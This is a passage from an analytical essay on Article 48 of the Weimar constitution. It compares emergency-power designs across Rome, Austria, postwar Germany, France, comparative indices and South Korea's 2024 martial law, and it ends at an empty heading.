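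Hitler and Frick wanted to hang van der Lubbe for a crime that had not carried the death penalty when he committed it. Hindenburg had objected to imposing the penalty retroactively by emergency decree, but on 29 March the cabinet passed its own law applying section 5 of the February decree to acts committed since 31 January.

The Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if a new government replaced the existing one. The first enabling act of 1923 had ended as soon as the Social Democrats left the cabinet. When Hugenberg left Hitler's cabinet in June 1933, the government kept using the act. By then no independent body could declare that it had lapsed. An all-Nazi Reichstag extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

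### Fraenkel's argument

In *The Dual State* (1941), Ernst Fraenkel, a Social Democratic lawyer who had practised in Berlin until 1938, called the February decree the Nazi state's "constitutional charter". He described two systems existing side by side. In the "normative state", courts still applied statutes to contracts, property and ordinary crime. In the "prerogative state", the police and the party acted without legal limits. The decree had removed political matters from the protection of the law, and the regime decided what was political. Any dispute could therefore pass from the courts to the police, and ordinary law survived only where the regime found it useful.

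Raithel and Strenge accept that the decree was fundamental but think that labels such as Fraenkel's understate the Enabling Act. Unlike the decree, the act gave the cabinet a general power to legislate, and it made the Reichstag's right to annul emergency decrees worthless. Their objection is fair if a constitution mainly determines who makes the law. Fraenkel was more concerned with what protected people from the state, and for prisoners the decree mattered more. The decree also came first, and without the arrests and the takeover of the Länder, Hitler would have faced a less frightened Reichstag.

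The government repealed the first half of section 5 of the decree in 1935, and new criminal laws gradually made section 4 less important. The suspension of the seven rights lasted until the regime fell in 1945, although Article 48 allowed only a temporary suspension. For years the Gestapo, the secret police, relied on the suspension to imprison people without trial. A 1940 police circular instead justified unlimited powers for the Gestapo by citing its general task of building the National Socialist state.

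## How much of the collapse Article 48 explains

Most specialists now defend the Weimar constitution and attribute the republic's collapse to the depression, hostile elites and a shortage of convinced democrats. Article 48 is easy to blame because Hindenburg's decrees had been replacing legislation for almost three years when Hitler's government relied on it to suspend civil liberties in February 1933. In West Germany's early years most people thought the constitution had failed, as Voigt reports in *Aufbruch zur Demokratie* (2020). Some historians replied that the parties had given up governing before the decrees took over.

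### The constitution's design

The American political scientist Rossiter wrote in his comparative study *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) that techniques designed to defend the republic played "a considerable part in its destruction". He thought no government could survive a mortal danger to the nation if it ruled out dictatorship altogether. But he knew of no country besides Germany that had tied the power to deal with economic distress so closely to the power to deal with war and rebellion.

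Borowsky (2005), in *Zerstörung oder Zusammenbruch?*, emphasizes that Article 48 could become an instrument of presidential dictatorship when combined with the rights to appoint the chancellor and dissolve the Reichstag, as it did in July 1930. In framing this arrangement, Preuss and the sociologist Max Weber drew on a 1918 book by Robert Redslob, who held that "genuine" parliamentary government needed a head of state strong enough to balance parliament. An essay in APuZ (1987), a German journal of politics and contemporary history, dismisses Redslob's models as fictions.

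The choice was contested at the time. In June 1919 the Social Democrats resolved to cut the president's powers, but the liberal, Catholic and right-wing parties stopped them (Oliver Haardt and Christopher Clark, in Dreier and Waldhoff, *Das Wagnis der Demokratie*, 2018). Oscar Cohn of the Independent Social Democrats warned the Assembly not to assume that the president would always be a democrat with a democratic cabinet to advise him.

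Ebert used the same text more than 130 times by Voigt's count, and the republic survived, so the wording alone cannot have destroyed it. In March 1924 he dissolved the Reichstag to stop a majority from changing decrees issued under the enabling acts, and the cabinets that followed still depended on parliament. But Ebert's record is a weak defence of the clause, because Cohn was worried about Ebert's successors. A power that is safe only while a republican holds it is badly designed, even if it works well for several years.

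The events of 1932 are harder for critics of the design to explain. Kolb and Pyta, in *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter den Regierungen Papen und Schleicher*, distinguish presidential cabinets that the Reichstag tolerated from those it did not. Brüning could let the Reichstag meet from time to time, but Papen could not risk a single sitting. He could either keep dissolving the Reichstag, which no government could sustain politically for long, or break the constitution by postponing elections.

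In a memorandum of 22 August 1932, Papen's interior minister, Wilhelm von Gayl, proposed that the Reichstag should need a two-thirds majority to lift an emergency decree or vote out a government. He would hardly have proposed this if a simple majority had been powerless. Article 48 let a president govern for years without a majority's approval, but governing against a majority's open opposition was much harder.

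Critics have also blamed two other features of the constitution, with less reason. Proportional representation without a minimum share of the vote let up to fifteen parties into the Reichstag. A minimum would have kept out the smallest, but after 1930 the Nazis and Communists were not among them, and their combined share of the seats would have grown. The Reichstag could also vote out a chancellor without agreeing on a replacement, but none of the last four chancellors before Hitler fell that way. Müller's coalition split, Hindenburg dropped Brüning and Papen, and Schleicher resigned when Hindenburg refused to dissolve the Reichstag for him.

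### Whether the parties had already given up

The historian Karl Dietrich Erdmann, whom Borowsky quotes, argued that Weimar's parliamentary system collapsed because the parties on the two wings of Müller's coalition no longer had the strength or the will to compromise, not because anyone overthrew it from outside. Werner Conze, who wrote on the crisis in 1954, regarded Brüning's government as the last attempt to save democracy. On this view, presidential decrees filled a gap that the parties had left.

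Others have dated the end of parliamentary government similarly. Rosenberg's *A History of the German Republic* (1936), written in exile and from the left, titles its chapter on 1928–1930 "The End". An essay in APuZ (1960) concludes that the party state had shut itself down two or three years before Hitler's one-party rule began. *Zwischen den Kriegen*, an essay on the 1930 election, adopts Conze's phrase "structural permanent crisis" and describes the depression as merely the occasion for presidential government.

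The quarrel that ended Müller's coalition in March 1930 is good evidence for this view. The unemployment insurance scheme of 1927 could support 800,000 people from its ordinary funds and another 600,000 from a reserve. By the winter of 1928–1929 almost three million were out of work, and the state had to lend the scheme money. The trade unions wanted to raise contributions from 3.5 to 4 per cent. Employers and the German People's Party, which represented business in the coalition, wanted to cut benefits.

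Brüning, who then led the Centre's deputies, proposed a compromise. Contributions would stay at 3.5 per cent, the state would add 140 million marks, and the coalition would reopen the question if the money ran out. The People's Party agreed. Müller and two other Social Democratic ministers also supported it, but the labour minister, Rudolf Wissell, sided with the unions, and the Social Democratic deputies rejected the plan. The cabinet resigned the same day, 27 March.

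Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Weimar Republic* blames both the right wing of the People's Party and the left wing of the Social Democrats for the failure to agree. But the Social Democrats, who had the most to lose if parliamentary government ended, were the last to refuse. They suspected that employers wanted to abolish unemployment insurance altogether, with some grounds, since heavy industry in the Ruhr had locked out 250,000 workers in 1928. Borowsky still calls the refusal a tactical and strategic mistake, because the party took the blame for the break and had no plan for what to do next.

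### What Hindenburg's circle had planned

Hindenburg's advisers had been preparing to replace the coalition for months. Borowsky writes that Schleicher and Meissner told Brüning in December 1929 that the president would not keep Müller in office once the Reichstag had passed the Young Plan, a new schedule for reparations. In January 1930 people around Hindenburg were describing a coming "Hindenburg cabinet" as anti-parliamentary and anti-Marxist. The president would form it without negotiating with the parties and would support it with Article 48 and his power to dissolve the Reichstag, although he refused to let Müller use Article 48.

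Wilhelm Groener, the defence minister in Müller's own cabinet, knew that something was under way. *Fascism in Germany* (Blick, 1975), a partisan Marxist history, quotes him as saying in January 1930 that his "cardinal for political affairs", meaning Schleicher, had been doing excellent work behind the scenes. Groener added, "I have the best trumps". Brüning then formed his government within two days of being commissioned, and *The Brüning Cabinet*, from German History in Documents and Images, also takes this speed as a sign of long preparation.

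The historian Eberhard Kolb rejected Erdmann's account, arguing in 1984 that a small group had deliberately begun to dismantle parliamentary government in 1929–1930, before the coalition failed and before the Nazis became a mass movement. Hindenburg, Brüning, Groener and Schleicher in effect led Germany from March 1930 to May 1932, according to a 1961 essay in APuZ.

Kolb has the better case, though the plan does not explain why the Social Democrats turned down terms that the People's Party had accepted. Hindenburg intended to remove Müller whatever the parties agreed on unemployment insurance. Article 48 made this practical, because a minority cabinet without decree powers would have had to find votes for each bill, and a majority that held together could have blocked it. The plan also gave anyone on the right who knew of it less reason to compromise, because they could expect a government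 without the Social Democrats if the talks failed.

Timm notes that no majority formed in the Reichstag after Müller's coalition broke up. This doesn't show that a majority was impossible, because Hindenburg turned to Brüning the next day, on condition that he govern without the Social Democrats, and nobody tried to rebuild the coalition.

Conze's defence of Brüning also looks weaker now. Brüning wrote in his memoirs that he had intended to restore the monarchy and hand the government to the parties of the right once reparations and the slump had ended. Karl Dietrich Bracher, Conze's main opponent, had long argued that Brüning was the first chancellor in the dissolution of German democracy, and Borowsky thinks the memoirs settle the matter in Bracher's favour. The memoirs may not be reliable enough to settle it, but even without them, Brüning's conduct in July 1930 fits Bracher's account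 better than Conze's.

The argument about the parties is much stronger for the summer of 1932, when the Nazis and Communists could outvote all the other parties combined but would never have governed together. However, Kolb and Pyta point out that Hindenburg and Papen had dissolved the Reichstag elected in 1930, which could still function, and then cited the paralysis of its successor as a reason to break the constitution.

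The Nazis and the Centre also had just enough seats in the new Reichstag to form a majority government together. They negotiated that August, and Papen's ministers feared that they would succeed. Hitler would almost certainly have demanded to lead such a government, so a parliament able to form one would not necessarily have kept him out. For a few months, Papen's presidential cabinet was one of the obstacles to his taking office.

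### The defence of the constitution

Dreier and Waldhoff write in their preface that the republic failed because of many interlocking problems, including economic crises, attempted coups, the burden of the Versailles treaty and the elites' weak democratic convictions. They add that it certainly did not fail because of its constitution. Voigt thinks specialists now largely agree that the constitution was not "bad", and the legal historian Christoph Gusy called it a good constitution in bad times in the subtitle of a 2018 book.

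The best version of this argument is about how people used the constitution. Haardt and Clark blame parties that could not overcome their ideological differences, the misuse of particular articles and gross political misjudgements. Governments changed nineteen times before Hitler took power. The Communists, the Nationalists and later the Nazis brought cabinets down without intending to form new ones. The moderate parties also guarded their own interests, as when the small Bavarian People's Party held out against a higher beer tax during Müller's last crisis. A few years after the Assembly met, Preuss remarked that even the best constitution is useless if people apply it wrongly.

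Haardt and Clark also warn against interpreting the republic's history in light of what happened in 1933. The Assembly drew up the president's powers while there was fighting in Berlin and a soviet republic in Munich, and its members could not know who would hold the office in 1932. This is a fair defence of the framers but a weaker one of the clause, because Cohn had described the danger in 1919 without hindsight.

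Much of the recent praise also has little to do with emergency powers, so a historian can admire the constitution as a whole and still think Article 48 was a serious mistake. The constitution gave women the vote and included social rights, as well as a settlement between the state and the churches that West Germany largely adopted. Voigt himself accepts that the strong presidency and Article 48 invited criticism, although he blames practice more than the text.

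The depression alone was not enough to cause the collapse either, since France went through it too and remained a parliamentary democracy until 1940. In Germany the depression and Article 48 were also not fully separate causes, because Brüning's decrees made unemployment considerably worse if Ettmeier and colleagues' 2025 estimates are even roughly right.

Generals, landowners and industrialists had disliked the republic since 1919, but in 1930 Article 48 gave the men around Hindenburg a way to act on that dislike while claiming to obey the constitution. This mattered to Hindenburg, who according to Borowsky wanted to avoid an open breach of it if he could. So Dreier and Waldhoff go too far in ruling the constitution out as a cause. Article 48 made it much easier for a few people to end government by parliamentary majority, though it did not create the republic's enemies or the depression.

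### Austria, where the constitution had no such clause

Austria's 1920 constitution had nothing like Article 48. A 1929 amendment gave the president a narrow power to issue emergency decrees, but only with the consent of a parliamentary committee. Austrian democracy still ended by decree, a few weeks after Germany's.

Some Austrians saw the risk from the start. Wenninger (2022) describes a debate on 30 October 1918 in the provisional National Assembly, which wanted to keep the basic rights of the old imperial constitution. Alois Heilinger, a Christian Social deputy, asked the Assembly to at least suspend the emperor's old right to issue emergency decrees when parliament was blocked. He warned that a later government might otherwise use it to get round parliament, but a Social Democrat mocked him condescendingly.

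The danger came from another imperial law, an act of 24 July 1917 that authorised the government to take any measures needed to keep the wartime economy running and the population supplied. The republic kept it in force, although members of parliament criticised it from the beginning. Reiter-Zatloukal (2018), in *Von der Demokratie zur Diktatur*, calls it an authoritarian Trojan horse because governments later used it for much more than economic matters.

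In March 1933 the three presiding officers of the Austrian parliament resigned during a dispute over a vote. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss used the resignations to stop parliament from meeting again. According to Austria-Forum's *Kriegswirtschaftliches Ermächtigungsgesetz*, his government then based all its emergency decrees on the act of 1917 until an authoritarian constitution came into force in 1934. In May 1933 it used one of these decrees to disable the constitutional court, which might otherwise have struck down the others. Austria did not repeal the act until July 1946.

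The Austrian case shows that leaving emergency powers out of a constitution does not stop a government from using them. Dollfuss ignored the lawful emergency power available after 1929 and used an old statute that required nobody's consent. Austria's parliament had known about the statute for fifteen years without repealing it, much as the Reichstag never passed the law that Article 48 called for.

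The text of a constitution may still matter. Dollfuss had to stretch a wartime supply law to cover almost everything a government does, and he had to disable a court to get away with it. Hindenburg had a much better legal argument in 1930, and the German courts largely deferred to him. A president who cared about appearing lawful might have hesitated if he had only a supply law left over from a war to rely on, though we can't tell from Austria whether he would have.

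When war broke out in 1914, the Swiss parliament gave the government unlimited powers with no time limit, no parliamentary control and no basis in the constitution, as the historian Oliver Schneider describes, yet Swiss democracy survived. A state without an emergency clause may therefore improvise emergency powers in a crisis, and whether it recovers depends heavily on who holds them and whether parliament keeps functioning.

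### What might have gone differently

Haardt and Clark argue that Hindenburg would probably never have become president if the Communists had withdrawn their candidate, Ernst Thälmann, before the second round of the 1925 election. Hindenburg won 48.3 per cent, the Centre politician Wilhelm Marx 45.3 and Thälmann 6.4. Marx needed just over three points more. If Thälmann's other supporters had stayed at home, nearly half of them would have had to vote for Marx, a Catholic who had governed with their opponents. That was possible but far from certain. The consequences of a Marx victory are easier to judge. He would have had the same powers as Hindenburg, but he had no wish to exclude the Social Democrats and would have been in office until 1932.

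In March 1930, the Social Democrats could have accepted Brüning's compromise, or Hindenburg could have let Müller use Article 48 as Ebert had let earlier chancellors. Either would probably have kept the coalition cabinet going for some months. But unemployment was rising, so the insurance scheme would soon have needed more money, and the People's Party could have left the coalition and voted with the opposition to annul Müller's decrees. Hindenburg also wanted the cabinet gone. Even if rescued in March, the coalition seems unlikely to have survived the whole depression under him.

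Suppose the president had been unable to dissolve the Reichstag in July 1930 for annulling a decree. This counterfactual comes closest to isolating the effect of the constitution's design. Brüning would have had to bargain with the Social Democrats or Hugenberg, or resign. The Reichstag elected in May 1928, which included twelve Nazis, could have sat until May 1932, and there would have been no Nazi breakthrough in September 1930.

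Yet the next election would then have come near the bottom of the slump. Hitler won 36.8 per cent in the presidential run-off of April 1932, which suggests that a Reichstag elected the following month might have looked much like the one Germans elected in July. He might have done worse without the publicity and the 107 seats his party won in 1930. A better rule on dissolution would have given the parties almost two more years to find a majority, but it would not have guaranteed that they found one.

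One counterfactual is that Brüning stayed in office in May 1932. Conze saw his dismissal as the moment the dam broke, and Brüning always said he had fallen a hundred metres from the goal. The dates give this some support. The Allies cancelled reparations at Lausanne on 9 July, less than six weeks after he resigned. The Reichstag of 1930 could have sat until September 1934, and a majority of its members still tolerated him.

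Kolb and Pyta show that Hindenburg's advisers dropped Brüning because they wrongly expected the right, and perhaps the Centre, to tolerate the next cabinet in place of the Social Democrats. The Centre turned against the new chancellor, Papen, at once. Hitler at first promised support only for the election period, and it is unclear whether he ever gave a binding assurance for the time after it. Hindenburg and Schleicher later said that he had, and the Nazis denied it. Keeping Brüning was the most plausible of the late alternatives because it would have required no new majority and no breach of the constitution.

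It would not have restored parliamentary government, however, because Brüning did not want that. Hitler could also have run for president when Hindenburg died in August 1934, and winning would have given him the emergency powers.

Kolb and Pyta insist that Hitler's appointment was not inevitable and that historians should take seriously the plans to declare a state of emergency and postpone elections in the winter of 1932–1933. Papen's ministers had prepared for a general strike. A draft decree threatened strikers in vital services with prison and let the government declare any other business vital. The ministers also revived a volunteer organisation that had kept power stations and waterworks running during the strikes of the early 1920s.

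The plan needed the president's authority and an army willing to fight for it. In December the army's doubts stopped it. Papen and Gayl also wanted a new constitution with restricted voting rights and an upper house whose members the president would appoint for life. Kolb and Pyta think most Germans would have rejected this, though they do not rule out that officials, officers and business leaders would have accepted it. Success might have kept Hitler from power, but Papen meant to use the time without a parliament to replace the republic with an authoritarian state.

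## Separating the office that declares from the office that acts

Under Article 48 the president both decided whether an emergency existed and used the resulting powers. Someone who does both has a reason to find an emergency and to overlook its end. Constitutional thinkers have long proposed giving the two jobs to different people, with a declaring office to decide whether there is an emergency and an exercising office to use the powers.

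Legally separating the two offices is not enough if one controls the other, as the Kaiser controlled his army commanders in 1914. The declaring office must be able to refuse without being punished, and it will judge more carefully if it loses something by agreeing.

### The Roman dictatorship

The classic example comes from the Roman Republic. Two consuls, elected for a year, ran the government, and each could veto the other. In Rossiter's account, the Senate had to agree that the ordinary officials could not keep the republic safe. A consul then named a dictator. If the consuls did not act together, they drew lots to decide which of them would choose. An assembly formally conferred the dictator's powers, and the process rarely took more than two or three days.

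A Roman consul who appointed a dictator had to choose someone other than himself. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) argues that this gave consuls a strong reason to resist a dictatorship unless Rome really needed one, because they would be putting someone else above themselves. Hindenburg had the opposite incentive under Article 48, because invoking it expanded his own powers.

A Roman dictator could raise as many troops as he wanted, put people to death without appeal and issue orders with the force of law. But he depended on the Senate for money, could not start an offensive war and had no power over civil lawsuits. By the usual account, he left office when he finished his task, or after six months at most. In 363 BC the Romans appointed Lucius Manlius Imperiosus solely to perform a religious ceremony against a plague. When he tried to act as a full dictator, the tribunes forced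 him to resign. Rossiter counts about ninety dictatorships in three hundred years and says that none broke the time limit, and Ackerman repeats the claim.

Historians now doubt that formal limits were the main restraint on Roman dictators. According to van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship*, very few ancient sources mention a fixed six-month term, and six of the 94 recorded dictators stayed well beyond it without recorded controversy. Several also passed laws that changed the structure of government, which dictators supposedly could not do. Van den Berge, following the legal historian Marc de Wilde, thinks informal restraints mattered more, above all *fides*, the good faith that Romans expected of an official as a matter of law, religion and personal honour. Lazar (2009), in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship*, similarly calls the institution "widely cited but ill understood" and treats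 formal rules as only one of several checks on power.

These findings concern how long dictators served and what they did, so they don't undermine the rule about the consuls. But they make Rome weaker evidence that formal rules work in general, because a country that copied the Roman procedure without the Roman sense of honour might get a very different result.

The two dictators who did most to discredit the office both controlled their own appointments. Sulla took the dictatorship in 82 BC after winning a civil war, and Caesar had himself appointed four times and finally for life. That fits the case for separation, but both men also commanded armies that nobody in Rome could resist, so no rule about appointments would have stopped them.

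The Roman division also did little to protect people outside the governing class. Rossiter thinks the Senate used the dictatorship at least four times to put down the plebeians, the common citizens. The Senate and the dictator were separate, but on those occasions they wanted the same thing.

### Rossiter's criteria

Rossiter used the phrase "constitutional dictatorship" for any lawful concentration of power in an emergency. In 1948 he proposed eleven tests for it, which in shortened form are:

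1. Nobody should begin one unless preserving the state and its constitution requires it.
2. The people who will hold the powers should not decide that it begins.
3. The decision that begins it should also provide for its end.
4. Every use of the powers should have a basis in law.
5. The government should change no more rights or procedures than the crisis requires.
6. Its measures should not be permanent.
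7. The people in charge should represent every group that supports the existing constitution.
8. Officials should answer for what they did.
9. The people who hold the powers should not decide when it ends.
10. It should not outlast the crisis.
11. Afterwards the state should return as nearly as possible to its earlier condition.

The second and ninth tests contain the rule of separation. Article 48 failed the second outright. It met the ninth only in part, because a Reichstag majority could end a measure but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. It also failed the third, because it did not require decrees to have an end date.

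Rossiter did not think governments could always pass his tests. He said Abraham Lincoln, whom he considered the greatest of constitutional dictators, had no alternative to taking emergency powers on his own authority at the start of the American Civil War. Rossiter also admitted that a parliament with the formal right to declare an emergency often follows the executive's wishes, especially where one disciplined party controls both. He thought the French state of siege came closest to meeting the second test, because the legislature declared it and the executive used the powers.

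He suggested that in the United States the president could declare an emergency provisionally, but Congress would have to vote at once on whether to confirm it, and only Congress could end it. This gives up strict separation for the first few hours or days in exchange for speed.

### Constitutional powers and temporary statutes

In 2004, the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino distinguished two ways of granting emergency powers. In the "neo-Roman" model, the constitution specifies special powers and who may use them. In the "legislative" model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that temporarily gives the executive extra powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, note that under the legislative model parliament is also expected to monitor how the executive uses the powers, investigate abuses and decide whether to extend them. Ferejohn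 and Pasquino thought stable democracies had largely stopped using their constitutional emergency powers and now preferred statutes.

Germany used the constitutional and legislative models at once in the autumn of 1923, but only the enabling acts separated the two offices, since the Reichstag granted the powers and the cabinet used them. The legislative model lets a parliament fit the powers to the crisis. Its weakness is that the limits depend on the majority at the time, whereas a constitution can set them in advance.

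### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman, writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, argues that a terrorist attack on an established democracy does not usually threaten the state's existence. In his view, the government therefore needs special powers only for a short time, mainly to prevent a second attack and calm the public, and the greater danger is that it will keep them.

He proposes making an emergency harder to renew the longer it lasts. The executive may act alone only until parliament can meet. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for about two months. Further periods of two months require 60 per cent of the vote, then 70, then 80. At 80 per cent, a little over a fifth of the members can stop it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and any extension after the first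 needs 60 per cent.

Under the scheme, the powers end unless a majority votes to keep them. This reverses the default in Article 48, as the draft of January 1919 would have done. The Reichstag's votes under Brüning give a rough idea of what rising majorities would have meant. In the five main recorded votes on annulment between December 1930 and October 1931, the deputies who wanted to keep the decrees had between 53 and 59 per cent of the yes and no votes. Brüning would have won all five votes under a simple-majority rule and lost all five if 60 per cent had been required. Deputies might have voted differently if asked to renew the powers, and the Social Democrats would have found it harder to call a yes vote mere toleration.

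Losing those votes might not have helped the republic. The votes against Brüning came mostly from the Nazis, the Communists and Hugenberg's Nationalists, so the 60 per cent rule would have given those parties a veto. Ackerman's scheme relies on a minority that wants normal government back. In a parliament where two-fifths of the members want no parliament, the scheme would end the emergency powers without making ordinary legislation any easier to pass.

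### The German and French provisions

The Basic Law, adopted in West Germany in 1949, is still Germany's constitution. Articles 115a to 115l, which parliament added in 1968, cover a "state of defence", meaning an armed attack on German territory or the immediate threat of one. Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 gives the president much broader powers. It came out of the Algerian crisis and the return to power of Charles de Gaulle, who wanted a strong presidency.

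| | Article 48 | German state of defence | French Article 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Considerable danger to public security and order | Armed attack, or the immediate threat of one | Serious and immediate threat to the nation or its institutions, which must also have stopped functioning properly |
| Who declares | President, with a minister's signature | Bundestag by two-thirds, with the Bundesrat's consent | President, after consulting the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council |
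| Who acts | President | Federal government; the chancellor commands the forces | President |
| Dissolving parliament | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Who can end it | President, or a Reichstag majority for each measure | Bundestag majority with the Bundesrat's consent | President |
| Outside review | Left to the courts to work out | Constitutional Court keeps all its functions | Constitutional Council gives a public opinion on whether the conditions still hold |

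The German text applies the separation rule strictly. The government must request the declaration of a state of defence, but the Bundestag, the elected parliament, makes it. This requires two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder. Command of the armed forces then passes from the defence minister to the chancellor. Parliament can end the state of defence at any time by a simple majority, which makes it much easier to end than to declare.

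Under the Basic Law, if the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot meet in time to vote, a Joint Committee decides in its place, also by a two-thirds majority. The committee has 48 members, two-thirds of them from the Bundestag in proportion to party strength and the rest from the Bundesrat. The Bundestag members may not belong to the government, so the office that declares the emergency remains separate from the office that acts on it even when the committee decides.

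If an armed attack has begun and neither body can decide at once, the law treats the state of defence as declared from the moment the attack started. The federal president announces that time as soon as circumstances allow. In those first hours, the government presumably has to judge for itself whether the condition is met. But the exception covers only an actual attack, which is hard to invent, not a threatened one.

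Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how well this would work. The state of defence also does not cover the kind of emergency for which presidents used Article 48. Against an internal threat to the democratic order, the federal government can itself take control of Land police forces and, if they prove inadequate, send in the army against organised armed rebels. It must stop using the army if the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. The 1968 amendments separated the two offices for war, but for internal unrest they kept something close to the Reichstag's old right to annul emergency measures. The government's powers are now much narrower, and parliament is far harder to dissolve.

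In France the president both declares the emergency and uses the powers. The people he must consult cannot stop him, and Article 16 does not require a minister's countersignature, although even decrees under Article 48 needed one. But Parliament meets automatically, and the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly while he holds the powers. Since 2008 the heads of the two chambers, or sixty members of either, can ask the Constitutional Council after thirty days whether the conditions still apply. After sixty days the Council examines the question on its own initiative.

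De Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16. He invoked it on 23 April 1961, after four retired generals seized Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until 29 September. Parliament sat while he held them, but in September the president of the National Assembly refused to admit a motion of no confidence in the government. Had the 2008 rules been in force, the Council would have had to state publicly in June whether the emergency continued. That might have embarrassed de Gaulle into giving up the powers sooner, although the Council's opinion would not have ended them by itself.

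Ackerman considers the French model wholly unsuitable for dealing with terrorism because it lets the president do whatever he thinks necessary for as long as he thinks appropriate. This is a good objection, but the president cannot dissolve parliament while using the emergency powers, the way Hindenburg did in July 1930, so parliament can still start proceedings to remove him if he abuses them.

### What other constitutions provide

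About nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt, who are economists, studied 351 constitutions, past and present, using data from the Comparative Constitutions Project. The number with usable information differs from question to question. They found the following changes:

| Share of emergency constitutions | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state can declare | 59% (1950) | 81% (2017) |
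| Another body must approve | 44% (1950) | 56% (2017) |
| Express ban on dissolving parliament | 3.9% (1979) | 15% (2017) |

No emergency constitution adopted before 1950 expressly banned dissolving the legislature, so the Weimar framers had no established safeguard to follow. Bjørnskov and Voigt also cite figures from the political scientist Linda Camp Keith showing that the share of constitutions that give the legislature the right to declare an emergency rose from 4.2 per cent in 1979 to 10 per cent in 2010. The share that set a time limit and require parliament to approve any extension rose from 19 to 36 per cent.

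Most constitution-makers have not strictly separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to act under it. They have let one person declare an emergency, but have added approval requirements, time limits or a ban on dissolving parliament. Much of the shift towards declaration by one person came with decolonisation, when many newly independent states gave that power to the head of state.

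Where a constitution requires approval, it does not always have to come from parliament. The approving body is one chamber of parliament in 39 per cent of cases, both chambers in 19 per cent, and the cabinet in 14 per cent. These figures add up to more than 56 per cent, the share of emergency constitutions that require approval, so they are presumably percentages of that group. If so, only about a third of all emergency constitutions require parliament's consent.

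The figure for heads of state may mislead in the other direction, because many of them act only on the government's advice. India's largely ceremonial president signed the emergency proclamation of 25 June 1975 at the request of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. The constitution named one person to declare an emergency and others to act on it, but Gandhi in effect did both.

### Scoring Article 48

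Bjørnskov and Voigt's Index of Emergency Powers is the average of six features, each scored in points and then converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score means more power for the executive. The first three features measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other three measure what it gains by declaring one.

Their list includes Germany's constitutions of 1871 and 1949 but not the one of 1919, so they publish no score for Article 48. The unofficial coding below applies their summary rules to the text of Article 48.

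| Feature | Weimar constitution | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to declare | President, with a minister's signature | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Approval | None required | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Conditions | Danger to public security and order | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Dissolution of parliament | Possible during the emergency | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Suspension of rights | Some rights | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Censorship and expropriation | Both possible once the president suspends Articles 118 and 153 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

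The index is then

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67 + 1) / 6 ≈ 0.94.

Article 48 loses points only for its list of seven rights. A more generous coder could count the countersignature as government approval (0.67) and the lack of a formal declaration as a vague rule about who declares (0.50). That would lower the score to about 0.81.

Both results are higher than any individual score Bjørnskov and Voigt mention in the chapter. They give Hungary's 2011 constitution 0.71, Brazil's 1937 constitution 0.55 and Poland's 1935 constitution 0.53. But their scores draw on more detailed data than the summary rules contain, so ranking Article 48 against them would be rash. The results mainly confirm that the clause had almost none of the limits the index measures.

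The index does not count the Reichstag's right to annul, because none of the six features covers who can end an emergency. It also adds up the features as if they worked independently, a method Bjørnskov and Voigt chose because no accepted theory explains how the features interact. In Germany they interacted strongly. A ban on dissolving the Reichstag would have lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.78, but it would have made the right to annul effective.

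### Evidence on outcomes

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If four democracies in a hundred would otherwise decline in a given year, for example, seven would do so under a state of emergency, so most democracies that declare one do not decline.

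Emergencies may not cause all of the decline associated with them, because a democracy with a rebellion or an ambitious president is more likely both to declare an emergency and to decline. Statistical controls can remove only some of this effect. The finding also compares emergencies with ordinary times, not constitutions that separate the two offices with those that don't, so it supports caution about emergency powers in general more than this particular rule.

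The comparison of constitutional texts is not very encouraging either. Bjørnskov and Voigt found the same average index, 0.31, for democracies and autocracies. One of their explanations is that autocrats ignore limits that look similar on paper. They do report that the type of emergency constitution is related to how readily governments declare an emergency in a real crisis, but a government that declares emergencies less often does not necessarily abuse its powers less.

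### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea tested a clause very like Article 48 in a single night. Article 77 of its constitution lets the president declare martial law in wartime or a comparable emergency. He must notify the National Assembly without delay and lift martial law if a majority of all its members demands it. Like Hindenburg, the president both decides that an emergency exists and uses the powers, but he cannot dissolve parliament as Hindenburg could.

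South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, although there was no war or uprising. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. A military order then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own, and soldiers entered the Assembly building.

Members climbed fences to get past the police while their staff barricaded the doors. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to lift martial law. The motion needed 151 votes. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The court found that there had been no emergency of the kind Article 77 requires,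 that Yoon had not properly discussed the decision with the cabinet, and that the prime minister and responsible ministers had not countersigned it.

The Korean case is better evidence for the ban on dissolving parliament than for separating the two offices, since Korea's constitution does not separate them. The president could not lawfully dissolve the Assembly, and it used its right to annul martial law within two and a half hours. If Yoon had needed the Assembly's consent beforehand, he could not have declared martial law lawfully, but he ignored several rules that night and might have ignored that one too.

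The outcome also depended on luck and on the soldiers' reluctance to use force. If troops had kept forty more members out, the motion would have failed and martial law would have continued. Under a rule like Ackerman's, by which the powers lapse unless parliament renews them, locking members out would not have extended the emergency. A president could still have kept the powers by force, but he could not have claimed to hold them legally.

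### Delay

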